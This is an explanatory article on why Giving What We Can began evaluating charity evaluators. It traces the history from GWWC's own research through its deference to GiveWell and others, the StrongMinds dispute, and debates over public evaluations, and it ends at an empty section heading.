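# Why Giving What We Can began evaluating charity evaluators

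## How did Giving What We Can choose charities before 2023?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to organisations that will use the money well. Toby Ord launched it in November 2009 with Will MacAskill, a fellow philosopher at Oxford. GWWC says that 64 people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million, and that volunteers did the work until the first full-time staff started in the summer of 2012. It now has more than 11,500 members.

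The 10% Pledge specifies how much members give but not who receives it, so members have always looked to GWWC for advice. For its first seven years, GWWC based that advice on its own research. After that, it mostly passed on other organisations' recommendations, and in 2023 it began investigating those organisations before relying on them.

An *evaluator* is an organisation that looks for cost-effective places to give. The best known is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 and which publishes a short list of recommended charities. Some evaluators are *grantmakers*, which pool donations in a *fund* and decide which projects receive the money. EA Funds is one, and its four main funds made $8.5 million of grants in 2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020). A donor who gives to a fund, such as Founders Pledge's climate fund, leaves the choice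 of charity to the fund's managers.

In November 2022, *Evaluating the evaluators*, by Giving What We Can (GWWC), used *fundraiser* to mean an organisation that collects money for opportunities others have found and has no research staff. Founders Pledge, which asks start-up founders to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies, was roughly in that position in early 2016. *Giving What We Can's 6 monthly update* (Hutchinson, 2016) described how GWWC's staff had researched and written a report for one of Founders Pledge's founders. Founders Pledge later built its own research team and became an evaluator.

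GWWC used the label *top-rated* for funds and charities that it actively recommended, not for everything available on its donation platform. Giving What We Can (2022) listed the Founders Pledge climate fund as top-rated in its recommendations for that year's giving season. The Clean Air Task Force, a charity that also works on climate change, was available on the platform without the label.

*Marginal cost-effectiveness* is the good that the next donation does, which can be much less than the average good that past donations did. Deworm the World, a charity that helps governments treat children for parasitic worms, is an example from the recommendations of Giving What We Can (2015). A foundation called Good Ventures was about to give it $10.8 million. GiveWell estimated that the charity would then have at least an even chance of getting through the next year without running short of money,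 and only a 5% chance of being able to spend a further $8.2 million. The programme was as good as before, but an extra donation might have had little to do. (GWWC kept recommending it that winter, so as not to disrupt its work, and warned that it might stop.)

### Its own research, 2009–2016

GWWC's early research was about global poverty, because until November 2014 the pledge covered only charities that help people in the developing world. GiveWell worked on the same subject, and the two organisations sometimes disagreed in public.

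Their best-documented disagreement was over GiveDirectly, a charity that gave very poor households in Kenya and Uganda about $1,000 each, unconditionally. In late 2012 GiveWell ranked it second among its recommended charities, below the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and above the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), another deworming charity. MacAskill, then GWWC's vice-president, objected that there was little evidence on unconditional transfers of this size and that GiveWell seemed not to care enough about cost-effectiveness. GWWC kept GiveDirectly off its own list.

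A year later there was more evidence. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, a co-founder of GiveDirectly, had run a randomised trial of the charity's programme in western Kenya. Households that received money had assets worth 58% more than the control group's and spent 19% more on food. The trial found no significant improvement in business profits, health or education. In Giving What We Can's *Why we (still) don't recommend GiveDirectly* (2014), Andreas Mogensen explained why GWWC had not changed its mind.

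The argument depended on a GiveWell model that treated both deworming and cash as investments. A child treated for worms may earn more as an adult, and a family given $1,000 may buy a metal roof and stop paying to repair thatch. In 2012 GiveWell had assumed that families would invest 75% of the money, and its staff's guesses at the return ranged from 5% to 54%. Mogensen calculated from the trial that families had invested about 30%, and the trial put the return on a metal roof at 7–14%. GiveWell had meanwhile become less optimistic about deworming too, so deworming stayed ahead of cash by about the same ratio.

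So GWWC used largely the same numbers as GiveWell, many of them GiveWell's own, but the two disagreed about how far to trust them. GWWC gave more weight to explicit cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell was warier of these estimates and gave more credit to charities that were open about their work and monitored their own results. Mogensen did not claim to resolve the disagreement. It isn't obvious that GWWC was right, because the case that deworming raises incomes rested mainly on two studies, and the trial was too short to detect any long-run gains from cash.

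By the end of 2015, GWWC's list of recommended charities had nearly converged with GiveWell's. GWWC recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, SCI, Deworm the World and Project Healthy Children, which helps governments add vitamins and minerals to staple foods. The first three were also GiveWell's top three choices, in that order. Only Project Healthy Children was GWWC's own pick, and GiveWell was already reviewing it.

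GWWC nonetheless wanted more researchers. In *Updates from Giving What We Can*, its executive director, Hutchinson (2015), wrote that GWWC's advantage lay in spotting "crucial considerations", especially in the academic literature. When a reader asked what this meant in practice and what GWWC could do better than GiveWell, GWWC gave the example of deworming. Some intestinal worms might protect people against malaria, in which case deworming could increase malaria, and GWWC recommended charities fighting both. GWWC had reviewed the studies, and GiveWell later cited the review in its own work on deworming. The effect didn't look too worrying in the end, but GWWC thought it could have been a near miss.

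The rest of the reply argued more broadly for keeping research in-house. GWWC thought that at least one organisation besides GiveWell should be following the evidence. Academic researchers mostly estimated the average cost-effectiveness of large programmes to help health ministries, and somebody had to work out what those averages implied for a particular charity. GWWC also needed people who could check its publicity and answer members' questions, and it felt more responsible for its advice now that members were giving millions of dollars a year. Finally, it worried about subjects that effective altruists had neglected, such as climate change.

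### The research ends, 2016–2017

GWWC dropped its plan to expand before the end of the year. In July 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the umbrella organisation to which GWWC belonged, merged GWWC with three of its other teams and put MacAskill in charge. In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) announced that in global health GWWC would simply recommend GiveWell's top charities. He wrote that having two similar lists had confused people, and that work so similar to GiveWell's added little compared with what the researchers could do instead.

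GWWC's last report on SCI, *Schistosomiasis Control Initiative* (late 2016), illustrates what he meant. The cost of a treatment ($1.26), the room for more funding and the history of the charity's accounting errors all came from GiveWell. GWWC's researchers made some additions, such as a calculation that deworming might save a year of healthy life for between $2.58 and $12.97 through reduced HIV infections alone. But they told readers that the studies behind this figure most likely did not reflect SCI's impact in practice, so it is hard to see the figure changing a donor's choice.

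MacAskill's reasons don't fully answer the argument for a second opinion, though. A second team reading the same evidence will usually agree with the first, but it is useful on the few occasions when the first has missed something. The malaria review was nearly one of those occasions. MacAskill was deciding how a small team should spend its time, and he did not claim that GiveWell's work needed no checking.

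The researchers moved on to a new project, tailored advice for major donors who wanted something other than GiveWell's top charities. They had been trying this out for six months, with clients that included start-up founders, Gordon Brown's commission on education financing and Alwaleed Philanthropies, a $30 billion foundation. CEA closed the project about six months later. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017), Tara Mac Aulay gave three reasons:

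- The project had moved less money than CEA expected. CEA had hoped for a steady stream of clients from Founders Pledge, but it was inefficient for Founders Pledge to rely on outside consultants. One of the researchers, Marinella Capriati, left to help it build a team of its own.
- The research added too little to that of GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker that began inside GiveWell. The team had meant to study areas which those two had not fully explored, but its expertise largely overlapped with theirs. James Snowden, another of the researchers, went to GiveWell.
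- CEA now planned to move donations through EA Funds, its new platform, which it expected to do several of the same jobs.

The second reason repeats MacAskill's point about duplication, but applies it to a project that CEA had designed to avoid duplication. Mac Aulay acknowledged that the position might change, but at the time CEA thought that research in GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's fields should be done inside those organisations.

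GWWC added a notice to its old reports saying that it no longer did its own research. It named GiveWell, the Open Philanthropy Project and J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, among the organisations it relied on instead. For a while, GWWC had almost no staff to do more than that. Julia Wise ran it from 2017 alongside other work at CEA, and no one worked on it full-time. In *Introducing Luke Freeman as Head of Giving What We Can!*, Wise and Luke Freeman (2020) acknowledged that it had needed more time and attention than Wise could give it. For advice on where to donate, the website mostly linked to GiveWell, EA Funds and Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health. The pledge still kept growing. GWWC had 4,454 members at the end of 2019, and they recorded more than $20 million of donations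 that year.

### Five trusted evaluators, 2020–2022

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided in 2020 that Giving What We Can (GWWC) would achieve more with its own leader and staff. It hired Luke Freeman, who had worked in marketing and technology and had taken the pledge in 2016. By December, GWWC was running independently of CEA's management, and CEA reported three times as many new pledges as in the same period of 2019.

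Pointing everyone to GiveWell would no longer have served all of these members. The change of wording in November 2014 had opened the pledge to people who thought they could do more good by helping animals or future generations than by fighting poverty, and GiveWell did not make recommendations for them. By March 2022, GWWC was also using Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge, according to an article by the University of Oxford (2022). Julian Hazell, who worked at GWWC, said in the same article that many members "place strong trust in our recommendations".

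GWWC was now *deferring*, meaning that it adopted an evaluator's recommendations without checking each charity itself. When GiveWell tightened the criteria for its top charities in August 2022 and cut the list to four, GWWC changed its own recommendations to match. It announced the change in *Update to our recommended Global Health and Development charities* (2022), where it called GiveWell its "primary evaluation partner" in that field. The charities that GiveWell had dropped stayed on the donation platform, but GWWC stopped recommending them. They included Deworm the World, which GWWC's own researchers had once recommended, and GiveDirectly, which those researchers had argued against. GWWC did not reassess either charity. GiveDirectly pointed out that GiveWell thought as highly of its work as before and had not directed any marginal funding to it since 2015. In practice, GiveWell had for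 years preferred other uses for additional money, as GWWC had in 2014.

That same month GWWC hired a director of research, Sjir Hoeijmakers, to review how it chose what to recommend. The first result was a new set of criteria for including funds and charities, which his team applied in time for the end-of-year giving season. Giving What We Can's *November Newsletter 2022* (2022) named five "trusted evaluators" with whom the team had drawn up the new list: GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Founders Pledge, EA Funds and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, mainly on protecting future generations. GWWC counted 12 top-rated funds and 14 top-rated charities, under the headings of human wellbeing, animal welfare and "creating a better future", and planned to add up to ten more funds and charities within weeks.

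GWWC recommended funds to most donors because choosing charities takes time and expertise. It compared these funds to investment funds, which spare people from picking individual stocks. Donors who wanted to choose for themselves could give to the top-rated charities. GWWC advised most people to look for an evaluator they could trust and who shared their values.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) decided which evaluators to trust using what it later called "rough heuristics". It considered an evaluator's public reputation among organisations and donors interested in effective giving, and whether the evaluator's stated approach seemed to fit what GWWC's donors wanted. The second test explains why the list was varied, since donors who care most about animals need a different evaluator from donors who care most about malaria. But an evaluator could pass both tests without anyone at GWWC examining how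 it reached its conclusions.

GWWC stopped assessing individual charities in 2016–17 and did not resume that work. In November 2022, it planned to change how it chose which evaluators to defer to, and it made that change in 2023.

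## What reasons did it give for evaluating evaluators?

Sjir Hoeijmakers and Michael Townsend, who then made up Giving What We Can's whole research team, announced the plan on 24 November 2022. They first counted more than 40 organisations and projects that were evaluators, fundraisers or both, of which over 25 were purely fundraisers. Giving What We Can said that in practice these fundraisers relied mainly on GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) and Founders Pledge.

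Hoeijmakers and Townsend thought that fundraisers and donors had "very little to go on" when they picked an evaluator. People seemed to rely on reputation, personal impressions and trust. Some may not have known of the alternatives, or may have kept an evaluator because they had always used it. GWWC had chosen its own five trusted evaluators in much the same way. The two researchers had checked their impression with some fundraisers, though they didn't say how many. A commenter from Ge Effektivt, a Swedish effective giving organisation, wrote on the day of the announcement that it had sometimes received questions about this.

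From this they concluded that the field needed two things:

1. a quality check on new and existing evaluators;
2. a single, accessible overview of the recommendations made by evaluators whose methods pass the check.

They expected both needs to grow along with the number of evaluators and fundraisers. Two months later, Hoeijmakers (2023) listed more than 50 initiatives in *Overview of effective giving organisations* and warned that he had not vetted them. Giving What We Can's *Other effective giving organisations* now has 44 names, but the two lists may use different criteria, so it's unclear whether the growth continued.

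For 2023, GWWC planned to examine evaluators' methods, share the findings with fundraisers, and promote the recommendations of evaluators that met the standard. It was willing to examine any evaluator that could be seen as doing the most good according to "some reasonably common worldview or value system", and admitted that it could never be perfectly neutral. It also warned that the first year's checks might fall short of the full quality check it intended.

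GWWC's researchers made a rough version of the overview without waiting for the checks. This was the *MVP evaluator database* (MVP is short for "minimum viable product"), which was meant for fundraisers. The researchers compiled it from evaluators' websites, and the evaluators had not verified the entries. Fundraisers could use it to find out which evaluators existed and how they worked, but not whether their work was good.

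In its announcement, GWWC promised better recommendations and lower transaction costs. Its other reasons, which it gave later, were that its research capacity was limited, that feedback to evaluators would be valuable, and that evaluating them would improve their incentives.

### Capacity and better recommendations

One reason was limited research capacity. The United States alone has more than a million charities, too many for one research team to assess. Giving What We Can counts just over a dozen evaluators and grantmakers focused on impact, few enough that a small team can hope to assess them all.

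The figure of a million charities is misleading, because nobody proposed to assess that many. GWWC's 2022 list had only 14 top-rated charities, about as many as there were evaluators. A team that could examine a dozen evaluators could presumably have examined those charities directly.

A better argument is that an evaluation of an evaluator stays useful for longer. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, relied on this when they stopped recommending The Humane League's campaigns to get companies to treat chickens better. They expected a charity's work to change faster than a grantmaker's way of choosing grants. So they still trusted their 2023 evaluation of the Animal Welfare Fund, one of the EA Funds, but no longer trusted the previous year's evidence on The Humane League, even though they had no new complaint about the charity. Funds also can't be checked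 charity by charity in advance, because their managers haven't yet chosen the grants that today's donations will pay for. That leaves only the managers' method to examine.

Giving What We Can knows less about individual charities because it evaluates evaluators instead. In 2023 it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' list of recommended charities, because the process behind the list didn't measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough. Giving What We Can had not assessed the listed charities individually, so it couldn't say whether they were worse than its own recommendations. It also can't help much with causes that have no evaluator.

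One reason was to improve recommendations. Some evaluators recommend different charities within the same cause area, so a fundraiser that lists GiveWell's choices but not another evaluator's has made a judgement about the two evaluators, even if nobody investigated either one. Giving What We Can's *Recommendations* called this evaluating evaluators "implicitly" and argued that the process could be more standardised and transparent.

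This seems right, and it means that fundraisers can't avoid the question by declining to do research. That doesn't show that explicit evaluations lead to better choices, though they did lead to different ones. ACE was among the three evaluators that fundraisers mostly relied on, but its charity list didn't pass. Showing that the new choices were better would require a separate measure of each charity's marginal cost-effectiveness, and people use evaluators because they lack such a measure.

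A commenter on the 2023 results asked why anyone should defer to Giving What We Can (GWWC) over specialists in animal welfare when it hadn't evaluated the charities itself. Hoeijmakers replied that GWWC wasn't asking for that. Its recommendations rested on the specialists' work, and its reports were meant to help donors use that work. The reply is fair, but GWWC still has to choose between specialists when they disagree, and it acknowledged that it generally lacked in-house expertise in their fields. It asked outside reviewers for input and focused on how evaluators reasoned and made grants, where it thought subject knowledge mattered less.

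Fundraisers wanted GWWC's evaluations. When GWWC asked 16 effective giving organisations which evaluations would be most useful, they preferred a few careful ones to many quick ones. Giv Effektivt, in Denmark, was planning to expand beyond global health, and its representative said the evaluations would play an important role in deciding how.

### Transaction costs

Fundraisers mostly kept separate relationships with each evaluator they used and with the charities they recommended. Hoeijmakers and Townsend thought this made extra work for everyone.

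A shared intermediary could reduce the number of relationships between fundraisers and evaluators. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 25 fundraisers each deal with three evaluators, which makes 25 × 3 = 75 relationships. If they all dealt only with one intermediary instead, there would be 25 + 3 = 28. The saving grows as more fundraisers or evaluators join. With ten evaluators, there would be 25 + 10 = 35 relationships instead of 25 × 10 = 250.

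The example counts all relationships equally, though some take much more work than others. A fundraiser can copy GiveWell's list with almost no effort, whereas an intermediary that investigates GiveWell has to request documents, ask questions and discuss its findings, and GiveWell has to respond. The old relationships may also continue. If fundraisers want GWWC's opinion of the evaluators but still want to talk to them directly, GWWC has added 28 relationships to the existing 75. The example also leaves out relationships with charities, where a shared intermediary might save more work.

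A larger omission is what happens when the intermediary is wrong. Suppose (these numbers are again invented) that each of the 25 fundraisers, choosing independently, has a 10% chance of relying on a poor evaluator. On average 2.5 of them will, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If they all instead follow a more careful intermediary, with only a 4% chance of approving a poor evaluator, the average falls to one, but there is a 4% chance that all 25 go wrong together. A shared mistake is also harder to notice, because no fundraiser has chosen differently, although it takes only one correction to fix.

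Most fundraisers already used the same three evaluators before 2023, so GWWC didn't create this risk, but it may not have reduced it much either. When GWWC launched its own Global Health and Wellbeing Fund in 2023, Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on its research, pointed out that the fund's grants would largely match those of two funds run by GiveWell and an EA Funds fund that GiveWell advised. Townsend agreed that they overlapped substantially. GWWC has since looked at two alternatives in global health, a Founders Pledge fund and the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's reported wellbeing, but decided not to rely on either. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), all of its global health fund still goes to GiveWell's All Grants Fund. If GiveWell makes a mistake that GWWC's checks don't catch, the overlapping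 funds are all exposed to it.

### Feedback and incentives

GWWC also hoped to give evaluators independent feedback. ACE called such feedback "both very rare and very welcome" in 2023, even though GWWC had just declined to rely on its charity list or to recommend its Movement Grants, a programme that funds animal advocacy groups. ACE then adjusted Movement Grants in response to the evaluation. A year later, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers found that ACE was choosing and sizing the grants better, and recommended the programme.

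*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* noted that GiveWell had made progress on all three weaknesses identified in 2023, in how clearly it explained its work, how it reviewed its forecasts, and how it handled uncertainty. The Happier Lives Institute called its own evaluation "a welcome push" but said it had already planned many of the proposed improvements. ACE also said it had already identified many of the problems GWWC raised. So the feedback did some good, but some of the improvements would probably have happened anyway.

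Unlike the feedback argument, the incentive argument also applies to evaluators that don't want criticism. Careless work can attract as much money as careful work if evaluators gain donors through reputation alone, but careful work attracts more if an outsider inspects it and donations depend on the verdict. Enough money is at stake for this to matter. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is hiring a Research Director*, an advert that closed in January 2026, put the donations that its recommendations inform at about $80 million a year. The announcement didn't mention incentives, but a year later, answering readers' questions in *AMA* (Hoeijmakers, Alana HF and Townsend, 2023), Townsend wrote that improving them had been "a good part of our motivation".

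Evaluators respond to what an outside reviewer rewards, though, which may not be the same as doing good. This came up in 2024 over the Founders Pledge Global Health and Development Fund, which makes small grants to young organisations. The fund aims for grants at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GWWC checked three of the fund's cost-effectiveness estimates, found errors and poorly justified guesses, and concluded it couldn't be confident the grants met that standard.

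Matt Lerner, the research director of Founders Pledge, replied that some errors were worth accepting, because estimating the value of a $50,000–$200,000 grant as carefully as GiveWell would takes time away from finding the next promising organisation. Rosie Bettle, who had run the fund before moving to GiveWell, worried that evaluations like this one would push grantmakers towards very large grants, which would hurt small organisations. She also asked whether three early estimates were better evidence than the fund's record. Several of its grantees had later won GiveWell's support, and she didn't yet consider any of the grants a failure.

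Aidan Whitfield, the GWWC researcher who worked on the evaluation, answered that GWWC didn't require precision. A rough estimate was enough if it showed that a grant cleared the bar on conservative assumptions. GWWC had checked three grants because it would tolerate some misses, but it found problems too often.

A commenter called Jason gave an example of why even random errors matter. A grantmaker is choosing among 100 possible grants, all worth about 10 units, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. It funds the 16 that look best. About 16% of random errors are more than one standard deviation above average, so those 16 will seem worth 13 or more, although they are worth no more than the rest. The errors average out over all 100 grants but not over the 16 it funds. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, agreed but noted that the effect shrinks when the grants'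 true values differ a lot, and that conservative estimates help to offset it.

GWWC's concern about errors was therefore reasonable, but Whitfield's reply doesn't fully answer Bettle's worry. Even if GWWC accepts rough estimates, a grantmaker that wants to pass next time has reason to spend more time on the documents GWWC will read. That would improve some grantmakers, but it might not improve a fund whose value lies in reaching small organisations early.

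### The research team

Hoeijmakers came to GWWC from Founders Pledge, an evaluator that GWWC later judged. As a senior researcher there, he had worked on women's empowerment, subjective wellbeing and the best time to give. According to Founders Pledge's *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, he also led the creation of its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to give them away later. This experience gave him inside knowledge of how evaluators work and an obvious conflict of interest, although GWWC's decision on the Founders Pledge global health fund doesn't look like favouritism.

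By November 2023, Alana HF had joined him and Townsend on the research team. Townsend wrote that there were still "only two of us" working directly on what to recommend, and gave this as a reason for not letting their personal views settle contested questions.

Hoeijmakers became acting and then interim chief executive during 2024, and Giving What We Can's *Sjir Hoeijmakers* dates his permanent appointment to that November. The advert for a research director a year later mentioned only one "current researcher". Giving What We Can's *A dedicated team that's passionate about effective giving* now lists Whitfield as researcher and Hannah Moulange and Clare Diane Harris as research associates, but no research director. According to another recruitment notice from 2026, Giving What We Can's *Join our team*, the research team reports directly to the chief executive and a new associate would report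 to Whitfield. So Whitfield appears to run the work day to day, with Hoeijmakers still in charge of it.

### Who evaluates GWWC?

The day after the announcement, a reader named Hendrik Broering asked where this would stop, since an evaluator of evaluators would presumably need an evaluator too. He wrote that the public would have to trust somebody at some point.

Hoeijmakers answered on 6 December that each layer of evaluation has to be justified by the value it adds. Evaluators are clearly useful because there are many charities and little independent information for comparing them, but Broering's objection would apply equally to evaluators, since charities already report on their own results. Hoeijmakers thought there were now enough evaluators and fundraisers to justify some work on a second layer, but that a third would not be worthwhile while the second contained at most one organisation.

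This answers the worry about an infinite regress. Each layer of evaluation has fewer things to examine than the one below it, so adding another layer soon costs more than it is worth, and one can stop there without contradiction.

The argument is less convincing on whether GWWC itself needs checking. As the only organisation evaluating evaluators, GWWC has no peer to be compared with, but it can still be wrong, and its mistakes matter more if everyone follows it. There was also a specific reason for an outside check in 2023, because GWWC was evaluating two of the EA Funds while it and EA Funds belonged to the same parent organisation, Effective Ventures. Hoeijmakers acknowledged the conflict of interest, but said that GWWC was under no pressure to recommend the funds and pointed to the criticisms in its reports. An occasional outside review could test that claim at far less cost than a permanent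 evaluator of GWWC.

Hoeijmakers' standard also requires some idea of how much value the second layer adds. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* estimated that GWWC caused $6 of donations to highly effective charities for every $1 it spent. That figure measures how much money GWWC moved, so it would be the same whether or not the evaluations had led donors to better charities.

Broering's last point, that people must trust somebody in the end, is true, and Hoeijmakers didn't really dispute it. But GWWC can reduce how much they have to take on trust by publishing its reasons, so that the evaluators and other readers can look for mistakes in them, as Lerner and Bettle did. When the representative of Giv Effektivt joked in 2023 that the comments under the results would be the next layer of evaluation, Hoeijmakers agreed that they were "a bit" of one. This kind of check depends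 on who happens to comment, and the people who know most about an evaluation are often those it criticised. Readers also can't check an evaluation that isn't public, and by January 2023 a critic was arguing that GWWC should require public evaluations of the charities it recommended.

Hoeijmakers told Broering that the work shouldn't be "fully or forever centralised in GWWC". He wanted more fundraisers to have some research capacity of their own, and he didn't expect them simply to do as GWWC said. Independent research would reduce the risk of a shared mistake, but it would also lose some of the efficiency of having one intermediary. GWWC also hoped that the project would become "a critical institution" in effective giving, and it has not settled how centralised the work should be.

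## What did the StrongMinds dispute reveal about relying on evaluators?

StrongMinds is a charity that uses group talk therapy to treat depression in sub-Saharan Africa, mainly among women. Founders Pledge investigated it in March 2019 and judged it highly cost-effective. GWWC deferred to that judgement and labelled StrongMinds top-rated.

In late December 2022, an Effective Altruism Forum user called Simon_M objected to GWWC's "top rated" label for StrongMinds in *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*. He had long doubted the charity but wrote the post only after a blog alerted him to the label. He wanted GWWC to remove it until there was better evidence, though he didn't mind GWWC accepting donations for StrongMinds.

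### The evidence on StrongMinds

StrongMinds measures depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. Its last four quarterly reports showed an average drop of 13 points. But some of those patients would have improved without therapy, and in StrongMinds' second trial the therapy groups improved by only 4.5 points more than the comparison group. Founders Pledge had used the 4.5-point figure rather than the 13, and then reduced it further.

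Simon_M worried that the data were too poor to support either number. By his rough reading, just being surveyed was associated with a fall in depression scores of about 7.5 points in the first trial and 3 in the second. People may have exaggerated their symptoms at the start, since StrongMinds itself had found that some expected cash or goods, and they may have understated their symptoms at the end. StrongMinds counted 97% and 99% of patients as free of depression after the two trials. It later estimated that the true rate was closer to 85%, because the person running the therapy had also asked the survey questions, and then switched to outside data collectors.

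Simon_M also questioned Founders Pledge's model, which used a *disability weight* that rates a condition from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The model gave severe depression a weight of 0.66 and assumed that the weight falls in a straight line with the PHQ-9 score, so going from 24 points to 12 would lower the weight by 0.33, as would going from 12 to 0. Simon_M thought someone at 12 points was only mildly depressed, with a weight of about 0.15. Going from 24 to 12 would then lower the weight by 0.51, and going from 12 to 0 would lower it by only 0.15, less than half of what the model assumed. He estimated, with medium confidence, that correcting this would roughly halve the programme's cost-effectiveness.

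His main complaint was missing data. In 2017 StrongMinds had promised to keep following patients up after 6 or 12 months and to commission a randomised trial. He could find no follow-up beyond the early trials, and StrongMinds had put off the randomised trial, partly because it would cost $750,000 to $1 million, though a larger trial with the researcher Berk Özler was by then close to producing results. He also found some of the charity's marketing misleading. Its homepage implied that it was considered one of the world's most effective charities by Charity Navigator, an American charity-rating service, which hadn't assessed its impact.

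Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge replied within a day. He agreed that the evidence fell short of GiveWell's standard, but Founders Pledge didn't require it. Founders Pledge estimated a charity's expected value, discounting for weak evidence, and recommended charities to its members if they were at least as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. Lerner estimated that StrongMinds was about six times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, but said it still wasn't competitive with GiveWell's top charities. He relied heavily, "perhaps too much", on a 2002 randomised trial of the same kind of therapy in Uganda. Simon_M guessed that StrongMinds did less good per dollar than cash transfers.

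Lerner's figure came from a newer evaluation of StrongMinds, not from the 2019 report, which he called "deprecated". Founders Pledge had used effect sizes published by the Happier Lives Institute in the new evaluation, but had not published the evaluation itself. So Simon_M had criticised an analysis that Founders Pledge no longer used, and he couldn't see its replacement. Lerner thought this made little difference because both analyses rested on largely the same evidence, but he accepted that the lack of a public version was a fair objection.

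### GWWC's defence

In a long reply on 3 January 2023, Hoeijmakers explained that GWWC chose its evaluators first and then deferred to them. It generally lacked the capacity to review individual charities, and would depart from a trusted evaluator only in exceptional circumstances.

Hoeijmakers saw no such circumstances here. Simon_M had made some useful points, but Hoeijmakers thought Lerner had adequately explained why StrongMinds still met Founders Pledge's standard. Nearly all the important reasoning was public, in the 2019 report and the Happier Lives Institute's review. He would reconsider if new arguments came up or Founders Pledge couldn't support its claims, but so far he had seen no "red or even orange flags".

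Hoeijmakers also disclosed that he had co-written the 2019 report, and said none of Simon_M's criticisms was new to him. He no longer took the report's estimate literally and would lower it by quite a bit, as Founders Pledge had done internally, but he still expected StrongMinds to clear the bar. The report had already allowed for patients giving the answers they thought were wanted. He disagreed that it overweighted depression, since standard disability weights plausibly understate mental illness. Good trials are expensive, so a charity may do more good by spending the money on its programme. But he disliked some of the marketing, and believed he had told StrongMinds so in 2018.

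These answers are reasonable, but they aren't independent. GWWC relied on Founders Pledge's judgement of StrongMinds, and the person defending that decision for GWWC had helped form the judgement. He had only skimmed the Happier Lives Institute's newer analysis. He disclosed this, so readers could take it into account, and one commenter said the reply had increased their confidence in GWWC. The same commenter asked whether evidence good enough for a charity that could use about $2 million a year was still good enough for one seeking $20 million over two years.

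Readers also disagreed about what the label meant. One GWWC member defended GWWC by saying it listed StrongMinds only for donors' convenience, but backed down after learning that GiveDirectly was on the platform without the label. Hoeijmakers confirmed that GWWC actively and intentionally recommended StrongMinds.

### Kaufman's proposal

Jeff Kaufman, whose wife had once been GWWC's president, suggested a general rule in the comments and developed it in a post on 9 January. *GWWC Should Require Public Charity Evaluations* (Kaufman, 2023) proposed that GWWC reserve the top-rated label for charities with current public evaluations.

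StrongMinds was one of his examples. Its public evaluation was nearly four years old, so a donor couldn't learn from it how the charity's need for money had changed or whether there were new studies. His other example was Suvita, which promotes childhood vaccination in India. GWWC recommended it because Founders Pledge's global health fund had given it a grant in July 2022, and the page to which GWWC linked had a single paragraph about it. Kaufman thought a paragraph was fine for a fund making a $50,000 grant, but very little for a charity that GWWC was promoting directly to donors. (Founders Pledge had written a longer account, but hadn't linked to it from the rest of its site.)

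Like GWWC, Kaufman thought that most people should give through funds. He saw the main advantage of also recommending individual charities as helping donors who don't trust fund managers to decide in private. He argued that those donors gain nothing if the case for a charity is private too. A public evaluation helps them even if they don't read it, because an evaluator that has to make its case publicly is less likely to mislead them badly.

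Some people trust a fund but still prefer to give directly to a charity, for example to get tax relief. Donors could get tax relief in 22 countries on gifts to StrongMinds, but in only three on gifts through EA Funds. Kaufman thought these donors mostly needed GWWC to keep the charity on its platform, with or without a label.

GWWC had considered such a rule before the 2022 giving season and rejected it, and Hoeijmakers stood by that decision. He said very few charities had full, up-to-date public evaluations, with hardly any for mental health, protecting future generations or "meta" work, such as raising money for other effective charities. The rule would leave out areas where he thought evaluators had found very cost-effective places to give. He said evaluators often had good reasons not to publish, because in his experience public reports could take about half the time spent on an evaluation,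 and donors almost never read them. GWWC's goal was to identify the best places to give, whether or not they were the best documented.

On 10 January, Hoeijmakers added that donors who wanted a recent public evaluation could easily see on a charity's GWWC page whether there was one. That doesn't fit StrongMinds very well, because a donor who checked its page would have found an outdated public evaluation, the 2019 report, given as the reason for the recommendation. Hoeijmakers had already conceded that the page should have mentioned Founders Pledge's ongoing, partly unpublished research.

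His concern about losing whole areas was also weaker than it looked, because Kaufman's rule applied only to charities. GWWC could still recommend a fund in an area without public evaluations. Jason, another commenter, pointed out that all four of the global health funds GWWC recommended relied on GiveWell, so a charity that did badly under GiveWell's methods would still be shut out.

Jason also asked how old an evaluation could be and still count as current. Evaluators don't have the resources to re-examine mid-sized charities often, so a strict limit would favour large ones. He suggested that evaluators confirm every few years that nothing important had changed, up to a final expiry date. Alternatively, GWWC could lower its estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness as the public evaluation aged. In an invented example, an estimate that started at six times cash and fell by 20% a year would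 be about 2.5 times cash after four years. The charity would then lose its label if the bar were three times cash.

Kaufman replied that evaluations of small, fast-growing charities go out of date sooner than those of large, stable ones. If he and Jason are both right, evaluators can least justify the expense of new evaluations for the charities that most need them.

Sanjay, from the evaluator SoGive, supported the proposal. He said that SoGive had views on various charities, but that only its published views were robust enough for GWWC to adopt, because publishing forced SoGive to think carefully about its claims. If so, some of the time spent on a public report goes into checking the evaluation, and an evaluator that skips the report saves less than Hoeijmakers' figure suggests. Both men spoke from experience and offered no data.

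### An unpublished threshold

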